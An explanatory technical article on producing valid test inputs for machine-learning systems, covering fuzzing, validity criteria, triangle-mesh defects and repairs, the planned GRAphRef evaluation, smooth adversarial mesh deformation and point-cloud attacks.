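# Generating valid structured test inputs for machine-learning systems

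## What makes a test input valid, and why random changes break it

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by how often it is right on labelled data held back from training. People have to collect and label every item in this set, so it stays small and tends to lack rare situations. A test generator is a program that produces more inputs to expose failures of the model or of the larger software around it (the system under test). Most generators start from a seed, an existing input whose correct label is known, and apply a mutation to it, such as adding fog to a street photograph, slanting a stroke in a handwritten digit, or denting the 3D model of a car. If the model classified the seed correctly but gives the altered copy a different label, the generator reports a failure.

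A failure report is useful only if the model should be able to handle the altered copy of the input. A mutation can easily produce a file that no program will open or an image that nobody could identify, and a developer learns very little from a wrong answer on such data.

A test input also needs a correct label, because nobody can mark an answer wrong without knowing the right one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A person labelled the seed, but nobody has labelled the mutated copy, and paying for a new label each time would cancel the savings. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe the usual workaround, which is to keep the change small and assume that the seed's label still holds. This assumption is sometimes wrong. If a mutation adds a stroke that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, the generator wrongly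 records a failure when a model answers "7".

Many generators keep changes small by capping how far pixel values may differ from the seed image's. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) deliberately omits this cap. Fog, rain, motion blur and changes in lighting alter almost the whole image and can exceed a strict cap, yet a driver still sees the road sign. Omitting the cap increases the risk of changing an image too much.

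### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random mutations mostly repeat one another, so many generators borrow a search method from ordinary software testing called coverage-guided fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. It keeps any mutated input that reaches new code, mutates that one further, and discards the rest. *FrameShift* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2025) reports that such fuzzers have found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects through Google's OSS-Fuzz service.

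A toy program in the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer, illustrates the benefit. The program crashes only if its input begins with the three characters "HI!", and it checks them one at a time. Three bytes have 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations, so blind guessing would take a long time. But when an input begins with H, the program gets one line further than before, so the fuzzer keeps that input and searches for the I from there. In the sample run, the last logged step before the crash is input number 1,832.

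A neural network has no comparable lines to count, because much the same chain of multiplications and additions runs for every input. Researchers count neurons instead. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, trace the idea to a 2017 generator named DeepXplore. For a set of tests T and a threshold t that the tester chooses (0.5, for instance, or 0.75):

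neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one input in T) ÷ (number of neurons in the network)

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) uses LeNet-1, a small digit classifier with 52 neurons by this count, in its experiments. If a set of tests pushes 24 of those neurons over the threshold at least once, its coverage is 24/52, or about 0.46. The fuzzing loop then runs as before, mutating seeds from a queue and keeping the mutated inputs that raise coverage.

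Only weak evidence supports the hope that a wider range of internal activity exposes more errors, as running more lines of code does in ordinary programs. In one of the later experiments that Guo and colleagues review, neuron-based coverage had no significant correlation with the error rate on natural inputs.

### Programs that reject bad input, and networks that accept it

Ordinary programs usually check their inputs. A square-root function, for example, has a precondition (a requirement the caller must meet) that the number is not negative, and it raises an error otherwise. Dola and colleagues write the general pattern as a specification S: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {e}, which maps valid inputs to a result and all others to the error e. The code therefore has one part that checks the input, one that computes the result and one that handles errors, and a tester can tell which of them a given input exercised.

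A trained network computes a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ and accepts any array of the right shape. An animal classifier built for colour images 224 pixels square, for example, will accept any 150,528 numbers in that arrangement. Its last layer produces one score per animal, and the program reports the animal with the highest score. It therefore classifies even a photograph of a car as an animal, as Riccio and Tonella point out, and raises no exception. Developers can train a network to flag invalid inputs, but Dola and colleagues call this uncommon. Even then, the network's structure doesn't separate this check from the classification, and valid and invalid inputs activate largely the same neurons.

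The software underneath a network does have preconditions. Deep-learning libraries supply the operations, such as convolution, that developers use to build networks, and these operations reject incompatible arguments. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 29.1% of the inputs from a leading generator for such operations passed the checks; a learned model of which inputs are valid raised that to 60.7%. These checks would not reject the car, however, because they can test only the shape of its array, which is correct.

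In ordinary code, an invalid input mostly just wastes a little computing time, and the error message makes it easy to identify. It may even be useful, since error-handling code also has bugs, and LLVM recommends starting the fuzzer with a mixture of valid and invalid samples. A network, however, labels an invalid input like any other. The generator compares that label with the seed's label and records a mismatch as a failure, so a developer has to open the image to find out that it is invalid. Systems that read 3D models fall in between, because their file reader may reject a damaged mesh, but the network will process any that get through.

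### Four tests of validity

With no error message to rely on, the tester needs a definition of "valid". The word covers several requirements, and an input can meet one but fail another. The table gives an example of this for each requirement.

| Test | An input passes if | An example that passes | What the example fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structurally valid | it loads and meets the rules of its format and geometry | a laser scan of a street that includes points on the far side of an unbroken brick wall | physically possible |
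| Physically possible | the real sensor could have recorded it in a real scene | a sharp photograph of a car, given to an animal classifier | recognisable |
| Recognisable | a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain | a handwritten 1 with an added stroke that makes it a 7 | label-preserving |
| Label-preserving | its correct label is still the label of its seed | a mesh of a chair in which one triangle has collapsed to a line | structurally valid |

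Structural validity requires more than correct syntax. The Library of Congress' *STL (STereoLithography) File Format, ASCII*, which describes a text format for 3D surfaces, warns that a file can be easy to read as text and still contain gaps and holes that make the object impossible to print.

Riccio and Tonella define validity for deep learning as recognisability, which depends on the task. The car photograph that fails for an animal classifier is a valid input for a vehicle classifier. A recognisable input may still not keep its original label. In their study, people recognised 90% of one generator's altered house numbers as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the seed's digit. Where human judgement settles the correct label, though, a label-preserving input must be recognisable, because an input that nobody can label has no correct label to preserve.

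Realism is separate from validity, though papers often conflate the two. Riccio and Tonella distinguish them with the example of a digitally modified picture of a dog, which may look completely fake even though everyone can see it is an animal. Realism is also a matter of degree, whereas physical possibility is a yes-or-no question of whether the sensor could capture such a scene. A real photograph taken in strange light can look less realistic than a good forgery. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) asks human judges about label preservation and realism separately, and counts how often they are unsure whether the label still applies. It is stricter than Riccio and Tonella and treats cartoon-like images as arguably invalid even when the object is identifiable. That seems reasonable for a system that will only see camera images, but not for a program that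 sorts drawings.

Automatic scores are not enough to establish that an input is valid. *TestifAI* (2026) uses the Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far altered images depart from the originals, as a stand-in for validity. It shows that two images can have equal scores even when one is identifiable and the other is not. Many studies do not check validity at all. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies of coverage-guided generators report how many error-revealing inputs they produced, while 18 check validity automatically and 18 by hand, with considerable overlap.

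### Why random change breaks structure

Random changes break inputs partly because the risk of damage accumulates with each edit. Suppose a mutation consists of 100 independent edits, each harmless with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them are harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so nearly two thirds of the mutated inputs contain some damage. With 1,000 edits, only about one input in 23,000 escapes damage. To keep half of the inputs intact after 1,000 edits, each edit would have to be harmless with probability 0.9993. Real edits are seldom independent. Two bad edits may damage the same triangle, for example, in which case more inputs survive than the formula predicts. Even so, when a large input with many parts is mutated, each edit must be very unlikely to cause damage.

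How safe an edit is depends on the constraint, the checkable condition that the input must meet. Some constraints have slack, which is the distance between the current value and the forbidden one. Small noise is harmless as long as it changes the value by less than that distance. For example, every triangle in a mesh must have positive area. A right-angled triangle whose two short sides have length 1 has an area of 0.5. If noise moves each corner by at most 0.01 in any direction, the area changes by at most about 0.02, so it stays positive. The same noise can flatten or turn over a thin triangle with a height of 0.001.

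Images can also change somewhat and remain recognisable. A digit stays readable with a little noise on every pixel, but not with unlimited noise. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible settings, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and hardly any of them look like a digit. Riccio and Tonella describe the meaningful images as a tiny region within the space of all pixel arrays, and a generator can end up outside it.

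Any deviation, however small, breaks an exact constraint. Suppose two neighbouring triangles meet at a corner, the file stores that corner once for each triangle, and the mutation adds independent noise to both copies. If the noise on each coordinate is equally likely to be any of the 21 multiples of 0.001 from −0.01 to 0.01, the copies stay together only when all three coordinates receive matching shifts, which happens with probability 1/21³, or one in 9,261. Finer noise makes a match rarer, and with continuous noise the probability is zero. Meshes have to meet both exact constraints and constraints that allow some slack. GRAphRef, the framework in Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Generating Highly Structured Test Inputs Leveraging Constraint-Guided Graph Refinement*, requires an area above a small threshold and also requires each edge to belong to exactly one or two triangles.

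Green and colleagues measured how poorly random mutation works on file formats with exact constraints. Their test case, a command packet for a security chip, has three size fields. The first must equal the length of the whole packet, the second must fit within the data that remains, and the third must equal the length of the message at the end. Lengthening the message therefore requires increasing the first and third fields by the same amount. Five leading fuzzers each started from one valid packet and ran ten times, for 48 hours per run. None produced a packet of a new size that passed the third check. Two versions of the researchers' own tool, which works out which bytes are size fields and updates them after each change, found 14 and 8 such packets.

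Coverage guidance found "HI!" because each correct character reached new code. It helps much less with packets, because one with only some of its sizes corrected fails a check before it reaches the code that the fuzzer is meant to explore. Checksums are even harder to satisfy, and LLVM advises developers to build a special version of the program with such checks switched off. A trained network provides even less guidance, because it contains no validity checks whose passing could count as progress.

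### The same noise on two representations

How easily a change breaks a shared corner depends on how the file stores it. In an STL file, the common format for 3D printing, each triangle has its own copy of the coordinates of its three corners. According to the Library of Congress' *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family*, each triangle must share two corners with each of its neighbours. The file doesn't record which corners are shared, so a program has to infer this by comparing coordinates. Rock and Wozny (1991), in *A Flexible File Format for Solid Freeform Fabrication*, objected that this inference is slow and that small numerical errors make it ambiguous. They proposed listing each corner once and having the triangles refer to it by number.

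Their example, a model of a tooth, shows how much the choice of format matters. The model has 7,160 triangles and 3,582 corners. An STL version needs 21,480 corner records, about six per corner on average. Adding independent noise to those records separates practically all the copies, and the tooth breaks into loose triangles with a crack along every edge. The numbered version stores each corner once, so when noise moves a corner, every triangle that refers to it moves too. The tooth gets bumpy, but no crack can open at any noise level, because the triangles share corners through reference numbers, which the mutation doesn't change.

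Numbering the corners keeps faces joined when the corners move, but it doesn't prevent other errors. A large enough move can still push a corner through the opposite side of the object. Faces with more than three corners add another exact constraint, because their corners must all lie in one plane and random moves rarely keep them there. For example, adding noise to the corners of a cube with six square faces keeps the cube closed but bends its faces. Splitting each square into two triangles removes this constraint, because three points always lie in a plane.

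The protection also disappears if the mutation changes the file's bytes, as a general-purpose fuzzer's mutations do. OBJ, another widely used mesh format, is plain text with numbered corners. The Library of Congress' *Wavefront OBJ File Format* reproduces a complete cube in fourteen lines. Eight begin with "v" and give a corner's coordinates, such as "v 0.000000 2.000000 2.000000", and six begin with "f" and list the corners of a face, such as "f 1 2 3 4". About two thirds of the characters are digits. A byte can take 256 values and ten of these are digits, so a random byte that replaces a digit is itself a digit about 4% of the time. Most other replacements leave something that is no longer a number.

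Edits that do produce a legal number often test nothing or make the shape invalid. Changing the last decimal place moves a corner by only a few millionths of a unit. Changing "f 1 2 3 4" to "f 1 2 3 3" makes a face use one corner twice, and "f 1 2 3 9" refers to a corner that does not exist.

Damage to the letters can be harder to notice. A University of Illinois course page tells students writing an OBJ reader to skip any line that begins with an unfamiliar character. If a random edit turns the first "v" of the cube into a "w", such a reader drops that corner without reporting an error, and the number of every later corner falls by one. This one-byte change breaks all six faces: three refer to corner 8, which no longer exists, and the other three connect the wrong points. A stricter reader would reject the file, which is safer but wastes time when tests are generated in bulk. When Yang and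 colleagues used the byte-level fuzzer AFL to generate meshes for a neural network, 65% of the time went on meshes that the system rejected.

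## Triangle meshes and the repair of broken geometry

*MeshCNN* (Hanocka, Hertz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network that takes the triangles of a 3D model directly as input, without first converting the model to images or a grid of cubes. When Yang and colleagues tested AFL on this network, AFL spent 65% of its time on rejected meshes. Their own framework, GRAphRef, is meant to recover that time by repairing damaged meshes instead of discarding them, which requires an exact definition of damage.

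### What can go wrong in a mesh

A triangle mesh in numbered form lists the corner positions and then names three corners for each triangle. The order of the three matters, because it determines which side of the triangle faces outward. Geometry programs express this with the normal, an arrow at right angles to the triangle. For corners a, b and c, with × for the cross product:

N = (b − a) × (c − a)

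area = |N| ÷ 2

Seen from the tip of the arrow, the corners run anticlockwise. Swapping two of them reverses the arrow.

The points a = (0, 0, 0), b = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0.5, 0.01, 0) form a long thin triangle lying flat. Its normal is (0, 0, 0.01), which points straight up, and its area is 0.005. If a mutation lowers the y coordinate of c by 0.01, the triangle collapses onto its base and becomes degenerate, with zero area and no normal. If the mutation lowers c by 0.02 instead, the area is 0.005 again, but the triangle has turned over and its normal is (0, 0, −0.01). If another triangle lies flat on the other side of the base, the two now overlap like folded paper.

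MeshCNN describes each edge by five numbers: the angle between the two triangles that meet there and, for each triangle, an inner angle and the ratio of edge length to triangle height. A program calculates the angle between the triangles from their normals, so it is undefined if either triangle is degenerate and has no normal.

The network also depends on how triangles connect. On a closed surface such as a sphere, each edge should belong to exactly two triangles, while an edge on the rim of an open bowl belongs to only one. Zhou and Jacobson (2016), in *Thingi10K*, call a mesh edge-manifold if every edge away from a rim belongs to exactly two triangles. MeshCNN combines each edge's description with those of the other four edges in its two triangles. If three triangles shared an edge, it would have six neighbouring edges, but the calculation accepts only four.

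Zhou and Jacobson use a separate condition for corners, under which a mesh is vertex-manifold if the triangles around each corner form a single patch that could be flattened into a disc. Two pyramids that touch only at their tips fail this condition because the shared tip has two unconnected fans of triangles around it, even though every edge still belongs to two triangles.

Finally, two triangles may share a corner or an entire edge, but if they meet anywhere else, the mesh intersects itself. This condition takes the most computation to check because any two triangles in a model might cross, whereas the area test covers one triangle at a time and the edge test covers only immediate neighbours. Rock and Wozny's tooth, with 7,160 triangles, has about 25.6 million pairs. Programs skip most of these by first sorting the triangles by position. For the remaining pairs, Zhou and Jacobson insist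 on exact arithmetic, because a rounding error can produce a false intersection or hide a real one.

### How GRAphRef changes and repairs a mesh

GRAphRef first converts its input to a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. A mesh is almost a graph already, since its corners can serve as nodes and the sides of its triangles as links. Yang and colleagues chose graphs so that one tool could handle many kinds of data. A person still has to decide how to represent each kind as a graph, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can affect the results. For example, the nodes of an image might be single pixels or whole objects.

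The tool then mutates the graph with 20 operators, giving similar neighbours similar changes. This helps because a triangle is damaged when its corners move differently. Lowering c alone by 0.02 turns the thin triangle over, but lowering all three corners by 0.02 only moves it. A mutation can therefore move a whole region of the surface a long way, as long as neighbours move together.

After the mutation, a verifier checks the graph against a list of constraints. Yang and colleagues pair types of violation with repairs, and GRAphRef applies the matching repair before sending the mesh to the system under test.

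The language for these constraints comes from ISLa, a tool that generates structured text. Many text generators work from a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. A grammar for OBJ files can require the letter "f" and then at least three whole numbers, but it can't ensure that those numbers refer to corners that exist. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) lists such cross-references, along with checksums and numeric properties, among the things ordinary grammars cannot express. ISLa therefore adds logical formulas to the grammar and uses the general-purpose solver Z3 to find text that satisfies both. *FLAT* (2025) describes the formulas as essentially first-order logic over derivation trees, the diagrams that show how a grammar divides a text into parts. A formula for OBJ would require that, for every number in a face line, the file has a corner line at the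 position given by that number.

GRAphRef extends this approach from trees to graphs. Graphs suit meshes because an edge usually belongs to two triangles, whereas each part of a tree has only one parent.

Someone still has to write the formulas, which is harder than it looks. *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024) describes an attempt to use ISLa on MLIR, a family of program formats that compilers use internally. The first two constraints required only that a program define a value before using it and not define it twice. With these constraints, ISLa produced no valid inputs in either of two set-ups. With a more specialised grammar and three constraints, it generated only an operation that has no effect, and the researchers had to turn the constraints off to get the other 24 operations. The attempt included several days of debugging by a graduate student.

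### What the published constraints let through

The example constraints that Yang and colleagues publish for meshes contain a mistake of this kind. One requires every normal to have a positive z component, so that every triangle faces at least slightly upwards. No closed surface can satisfy it. To see why, scale each normal so that its length equals the area of its triangle. The result works out as

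½ (a × b + b × c + c × a)

with one term for each side. When all the triangles of a closed surface face outward, the neighbour across side ab lists those two corners in the opposite order. It contributes b × a, which is −(a × b), and the two terms cancel. The same happens at every edge, so the scaled normals add up to zero, and so do their z components. If any triangle faces up, another must face down.

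In an upright cube made of 12 triangles, ten break the rule. The two on top pass, but the eight on the sides have normals with a z component of exactly zero, and the two underneath have normals that point down. Reordering the corners of the bottom two would turn their normals upwards, but those triangles would then face into the cube, and reordering can't fix the side triangles at all. Only an open sheet, such as a terrain map, can satisfy the rule.

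The rule is presumably meant to stop triangles from turning over. Comparing each triangle's normal with its normal in the seed would do that much better. For the thin triangle, the two normals point in opposite directions. The comparison would need an exception for mutations that rotate the whole object.

The minimum-area check rejects collapsed triangles but accepts the thin triangle after it has turned over, because its area is 0.005 again. A fixed threshold also depends on the units. Shrinking a sound model to a tenth of its size divides every area by 100, so some triangles may fail even though the shape is the same.

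The rule that each edge must belong to one or two triangles excludes stray edges with no triangle and the book-spine arrangement that MeshCNN cannot process. However, because it permits edges with one triangle, it allows any number of holes. The STL tooth that noise has broken into loose triangles passes, because each edge of a loose triangle belongs to exactly one triangle. It also passes the area rule, provided that none of the triangles has collapsed. A limit based on the seed would catch it, for instance by forbidding any increase in the number of edges that have only one triangle. The two pyramids joined at their tips also pass the edge rule, which doesn't cover corners.

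The listing also permits self-intersection. If a corner of a cube moves through the opposite side, every triangle can still have a positive area and every edge can still belong to two triangles.

Whether a mesh defect matters depends on the system under test. MeshCNN calculates everything from an edge and its neighbours, so it will process a self-intersecting cube without difficulty. *CubePart* (2026), which generates 3D objects in separate parts, must determine during training whether a point lies inside or outside an object. Self-intersections, open surfaces and non-manifold edges all make that result unreliable.

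### Repairs that cause new damage

The obvious way to remove a collapsed triangle is to merge two of its corners, but this can create another defect, a non-manifold edge, as *Primal-Dual Mesh Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) shows. Suppose the repair merges corners a and b, and a nearby corner c has only a, b and d as neighbours. Before the merge, the triangles acd and bcd lie side by side. Afterwards they have the same three corners. The edge from the merged corner to d now belongs to four triangles, these two and the next triangle beyond each of them. MeshCNN merges corners to simplify a mesh between its layers, and for this reason it has to avoid merging the ends of any edge next to a corner with only three neighbours.

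Other simple repairs have their own drawbacks, whichever tool applies them.

| Defect | Simple repair | Possible new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed triangle | merge two of its corners | an edge that belongs to four triangles |
| Triangle that has turned over | move the corner back | the mesh returns towards its seed, and the test with it |
| Edge with three triangles | delete one of the triangles | a hole where the deleted triangle met its other neighbours |
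| Two triangles that cross | push one of them away | a collision with another part of the surface |

A repair program therefore has to recheck the mesh after each change, and it needs a limit on the number of rounds in case two repairs keep undoing each other.

Removing easily fixed defects from a mesh can still leave triangles that cross each other. The method in *OffsetCrust* (2025) constructs a new surface at a chosen distance from an existing one, then deletes duplicate corners and degenerate triangles. At one setting, an average of 0.056% of the triangles in its output still crossed others, and in the worst mesh 6% did. The average was 9.2% in an optimised version of the method.

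A more drastic solution is to rebuild the entire surface. *PICO* (2025), which reconstructs people touching objects, needed manifold meshes, but several in its source collection, Objaverse-LVIS, were non-manifold. It scattered 50,000 points over each object, fitted a new surface through them and discarded any result that was still non-manifold. *PaMO* (2025) describes a fast method for rebuilding and simplifying meshes on graphics processors. When it reduced 10,000 models to 1% of their triangles, more than 98% took under two seconds each. Its revised rebuilding step left no self-intersections in about 10,000 test cases, while the algorithm it improves on left some in eight cases.

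In testing, though, both the mutation and the rebuilding change the mesh. MeshCNN uses angles and edge lengths, so a rebuilt chair is a new input to it even if a person sees no difference. If the network's answer changes, the developer can't tell whether the mutation or the rebuilding caused it. Running the network on a rebuilt copy of the unmutated seed would show the effect of rebuilding alone.

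### The planned comparison and its measure of meaning

Yang and colleagues' July 2025 paper is a study plan and has no results for GRAphRef. The plan covers eight mesh-processing systems, including MeshCNN and HodgeNet. The 96 seeds come from 12 categories of ShapeNetCore, a large labelled collection of 3D models, and each tool gets 30 minutes per seed.

The evaluation will compare GRAphRef with three outside tools: AFL, which changes bytes; Saffron, which needs a handwritten grammar; and Mesh Attack, which shifts a mesh to fool a classifier. It will also compare GRAphRef with two reduced versions of itself, one without the repair step and one that doesn't make similar changes to neighbours. The reduced versions are the most useful comparisons. Almost any mesh-aware tool should produce fewer unreadable files than AFL, so beating AFL would be little evidence that repair is worthwhile.

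The plan counts an input as valid if it loads and causes no exception or topology warning. This is a sensible way to measure wasted time but a weak test of geometry. If the file reader doesn't check for folded or self-intersecting meshes, the network will accept them, so a tool could score 100% even if many of its meshes are broken.

The measure of preserved meaning has a more serious problem, because it counts a test generator's successes as losses of meaning. For each valid mutated mesh, Yang and colleagues will check whether the model gives the same answer as it gave for the seed. They call the share of matching answers the semantic consistency rate. But a test generator is meant to find meshes that keep the seed's meaning and still change the model's answer, and each one it finds lowers this rate.

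Suppose a generator alters 100 chairs, and 90 of them still look like chairs to a person. The model changes its answer on 20 of those 90, and these are the real errors the developer wants. The model still labels four of the 10 ruined shapes as chairs. The consistency rate is therefore (70 + 4) ÷ 100, or 74%, although the generator preserved the meaning of 90% of the chairs. A generator that changed nothing would have a consistency rate of 100%.

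An experiment on real networks shows how large the gap can be. In *RandomWalks for Adversarial Meshes*, Belder, Yefet and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate a mesh classifier and used it to find the corners that most influenced the classifier's answer. They moved those corners the most, but the changes were barely visible. On a test set of 30 kinds of shape, the accuracy of PD-MeshNet, the network from *Primal-Dual Mesh Convolutional Neural Networks*, fell from 99.7% to 18.3%. At most 18.6% of its answers can have stayed the same, made up of the 18.3% that were still right and the 0.3% that were wrong from the start. The planned measure would count over 80% of the meshes as having lost their meaning.

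Belder and colleagues instead showed 79 participants pairs of meshes from before and after the attack, with about 53 people judging each result, and asked whether both belonged to the original class. The researchers report that the changes did not mislead people.

Yang and colleagues' measure needs neither people nor labels, and it could be informative if two versions of GRAphRef exposed real errors equally often. A difference in consistency would then reflect a difference in how well the versions preserve the objects' meaning. However, there is no reason to expect them to expose errors equally often. A version that makes larger changes would probably both expose more errors and ruin more objects, and the consistency rate cannot separate these two effects.

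### Smooth deformation

GRAphRef keeps neighbours together by comparing them. Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations*, achieve something similar by restricting which movements are possible at all. Any set of shifts over a surface is a sum of simpler patterns, just as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The patterns come from the mesh's Laplacian, a matrix that records which corners are neighbours and the angles of the triangles between them. For a connected surface, the slowest pattern shifts every corner equally. The next few vary gradually from one end of the object to the other, and the fastest ones move neighbouring corners in opposite directions. The method keeps only the k slowest patterns:

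X′ = X + Φv

Here X holds the original positions, the columns of Φ are the k patterns, and v gives the amount of each pattern in the x, y and z directions. Mariani and colleagues use k = 40, so v contains 120 numbers. A typical animal mesh in this line of work has 3,889 corners and therefore 11,667 coordinates, so a mutation that adjusts only 120 numbers cannot move individual corners independently.

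Suppose the edges of a mesh are 0.01 long, and the mutation adds a wave with an amplitude of 0.05 and a wavelength of 1. Some corners move by five times the length of an edge, but the shifts of two neighbouring corners never differ by more than about 0.003. Shifting each corner independently by up to 0.05 would scramble the surface.

The method searches for a v that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong answer while changing the distances between nearby corners as little as possible. The search requires access to the classifier's parameters, which a fuzzer doesn't need. Mariani and colleagues compared the method with a standard attack that moves each corner separately. Their main measure of visible damage is curvature distortion, the average change in how sharply the surface bends at each corner.

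| Data and task | Movement | Attacks that succeeded | Average distance measure | Curvature distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies, by pose | separate | 63.8% | 0.043 | 21.6 |
| Human bodies, by pose | smooth | 100% | 0.062 | 3.1 |
| Faces, by person | separate | 89% | 0.003 | 10.0 |
| Faces, by person | smooth | 94% | 0.008 | 3.3 |
| Animals, by type | separate | 100% | 0.015 | 5.1 |
| Animals, by type | smooth | 100% | 0.036 | 2.5 |

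Smooth movement shifted the corners further in all three collections but bent the surface much less. Capping only that distance would therefore favor the method that does more visible damage. The failures were also useful for training. When the researchers added correctly labeled, smoothly altered meshes to the training data, accuracy on ordinary meshes rose from 90.1% to 94.2% for bodies, from 96.6% to 99.3% for faces and from 98.2% to 99.5% for animals.

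*SAGA*, by Stolik, Lang and Avidan, applies the idea to an autoencoder, a network that compresses a mesh and then reconstructs it. The altered meshes cause the autoencoder to reconstruct a different face or animal. *SAGA* also uses the slower patterns, although for animals it keeps 2,000, about half of the total, so "slow" is a loose description. It penalises changes in edge lengths, in the directions of normals, and in each corner's position relative to its neighbours. A network trained to spot the altered animals was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 90.9% of the time for an earlier attack designed for point clouds, which have no triangles to damage.

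The extended version of the paper, *SAGA* (2022), tests how much the restriction to slower patterns contributes. Without penalties, moving each corner separately produces a bumpy surface. With the same penalties as the smooth method, separate movement does slightly less damage to faces (a curvature distortion of 11.1 against 12.7) and slightly more to animals (9.5 against 7.8). So penalties on differences between neighbours can largely replace the restriction, but the search then covers 11,793 numbers for each face instead of 1,500. This is mildly encouraging for GRAphRef's neighbour rule, which is also local.

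Smoothness does not guarantee a valid mesh. Neither method adds or removes corners or edges, so the edge rule still holds if it held before, but areas and normals can become invalid. For example, lowering the middle of the thin triangle by 0.01 over a base of length 1 is a very gentle bend, but it flattens the triangle completely. Curvature distortion is averaged over thousands of corners, so one such collapse would barely change it. The mesh can also intersect itself. A hand resting near a hip is close to it in space but far away along the surface, so even a slow pattern can move the two independently and make them pass through each other. The penalties in *SAGA* don't prevent this, because they compare each part of the altered mesh only with its neighbours or with the original.

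Smooth deformation can also make objects look wrong. Mariani and colleagues show implausible results and say that their method needs further work before it suits rigid objects such as those in ShapeNet. People and animals bend, but a car that curves gently along its whole length looks unrealistic. GRAphRef's seeds come from ShapeNetCore, so smooth deformation in its present form cannot replace GRAphRef for those objects.

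### Defects in existing collections

Another difficulty with strict constraints is that many ordinary meshes violate them before any mutation. Zhou and Jacobson examined 10,000 models that the staff of Thingiverse, a website for sharing 3D-printing designs, had featured for their design, beauty and suitability for manufacture, and that users had typically already printed. On *Thingi10k*, the page that distributes the collection, they report that 45% of the models intersect themselves, 22% are non-manifold, 16% contain degenerate triangles and 11% are open. A generator that required meshes without self-intersections would reject nearly half of these models.

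Models made for display are worse. Zhou and Jacobson also searched a random sample of 2,000 models from ShapeNetCore for meshes that were closed, manifold and in one piece, and found none. If even 0.15% of the collection met this standard, a sample of that size would contain at least one such mesh 95% of the time. Many of the models consist of disconnected patches or isolated triangles, which don't matter in a rendered image. GRAphRef's 96 seeds come from this collection, so probably none of them is a clean closed surface. The rule that allows edges with one triangle still admits many of them, which is an advantage here.

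More recent collections have similar defects. *MeshCarve* (2026) reports that the artist-made meshes in Toys4K, a collection of toy models, are manifold almost everywhere. But on average, 23% of their edges belong to only one triangle, because artists often model thin parts as open sheets. The meshes also contain many slivers, like the thin triangle above, that a small shift can flatten.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using clean models, but this makes the tests less realistic. Zhou and Jacobson compared their collection with 116 academic models that an earlier group had chosen for their quality. All 116 were manifold, consistently oriented and free of degenerate triangles, which Zhou and Jacobson call unrealistically pristine. The Stanford bunny is probably the most popular test model in computer graphics, and they quote its creator, Greg Turk, as saying that it is "too good" for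 testing.

It is better to start from what the system under test requires. MeshCNN requires each edge to belong to at most two triangles, so a tester should enforce that rule and repair any seeds that break it. *Primal-Dual Mesh Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how to extend its network to edges with three triangles, and enforcing the same rule when testing a network with that extension would discard usable tests. Models in the ModelNet40 collection may have gaps and several separate pieces. Belder and colleagues did not repair them and attacked only the two networks that had published results on the collection.

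For defects that the system tolerates, the tester can reject only those mutated meshes that have more of them than their seeds. A chair that already intersects itself in three places could then serve as a seed, and a mutation that also pushed a leg through the seat would still be rejected. The generator has to count the defects in each seed only once.

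## Point clouds on object surfaces and in road scenes

A point cloud is a list of positions, each with x, y and z coordinates and sometimes an extra value such as the strength of a reflection. The order of the points has no meaning, and the list has none of the cross-references that make meshes fragile. A program that loads the list can detect little more than a missing number or, in some systems, the wrong number of points. If a mutation scatters the points of a chair at random through a cube, the file still loads and a classifier still assigns it an object label.

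The damage shows only in the geometry. The points represent measurements of surfaces, so a point that floats in the air beside a chair is wrong. Laser scanners add a stricter condition. A scanner of this kind, also known as a lidar, sends out pulses of light in a fixed pattern of directions and times their echoes. If a pulse leaves the scanner at s, travels in the direction u (an arrow of length 1) and meets the first solid surface after a distance r, the scanner records the point

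p = s + ru

A point is impossible if no beam goes towards it, or if something solid blocks the beam before it gets there, even when the point lies on a real surface.

The condition a test input must meet depends on the system under test. Researchers usually train classifiers of single objects on points scattered over the whole surface of a 3D model, including the back and underside, which no scanner could capture from one position. Test inputs for such a classifier need points that lie on a believable surface. A detector in a car works with scans from a known position, so its test inputs must also be scans that the sensor's beams could produce from there.

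### Moving the surface instead of the points

Many attacks on point-cloud classifiers shift each point separately. The shifts look harmless in a plot, but the points may no longer fit any plausible surface. One check is to fit a new surface through the altered points, sample new points from it and run the classifier again. The error should persist if it comes from the object's shape, but probably won't if it depends on the exact positions of particular points.

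*Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) introduced GeoA³, an attack designed to pass this test, but it mostly failed. In *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare it with their own Mesh Attack and with the KNN attack, which limits how far points move from their nearest neighbours. Each attack was meant to make a classifier choose a particular wrong label. GeoA³ and KNN had succeeded 100% of the time on the altered points themselves. The table shows how often each attack still worked on points from a surface.

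| Classifier | KNN attack | GeoA³ | Mesh Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.8% | 19.7% | 90.2% |
| PointNet++ | 6.2% | 11.2% | 98.0% |
| DGCNN | 4.2% | 8.2% | 59.4% |

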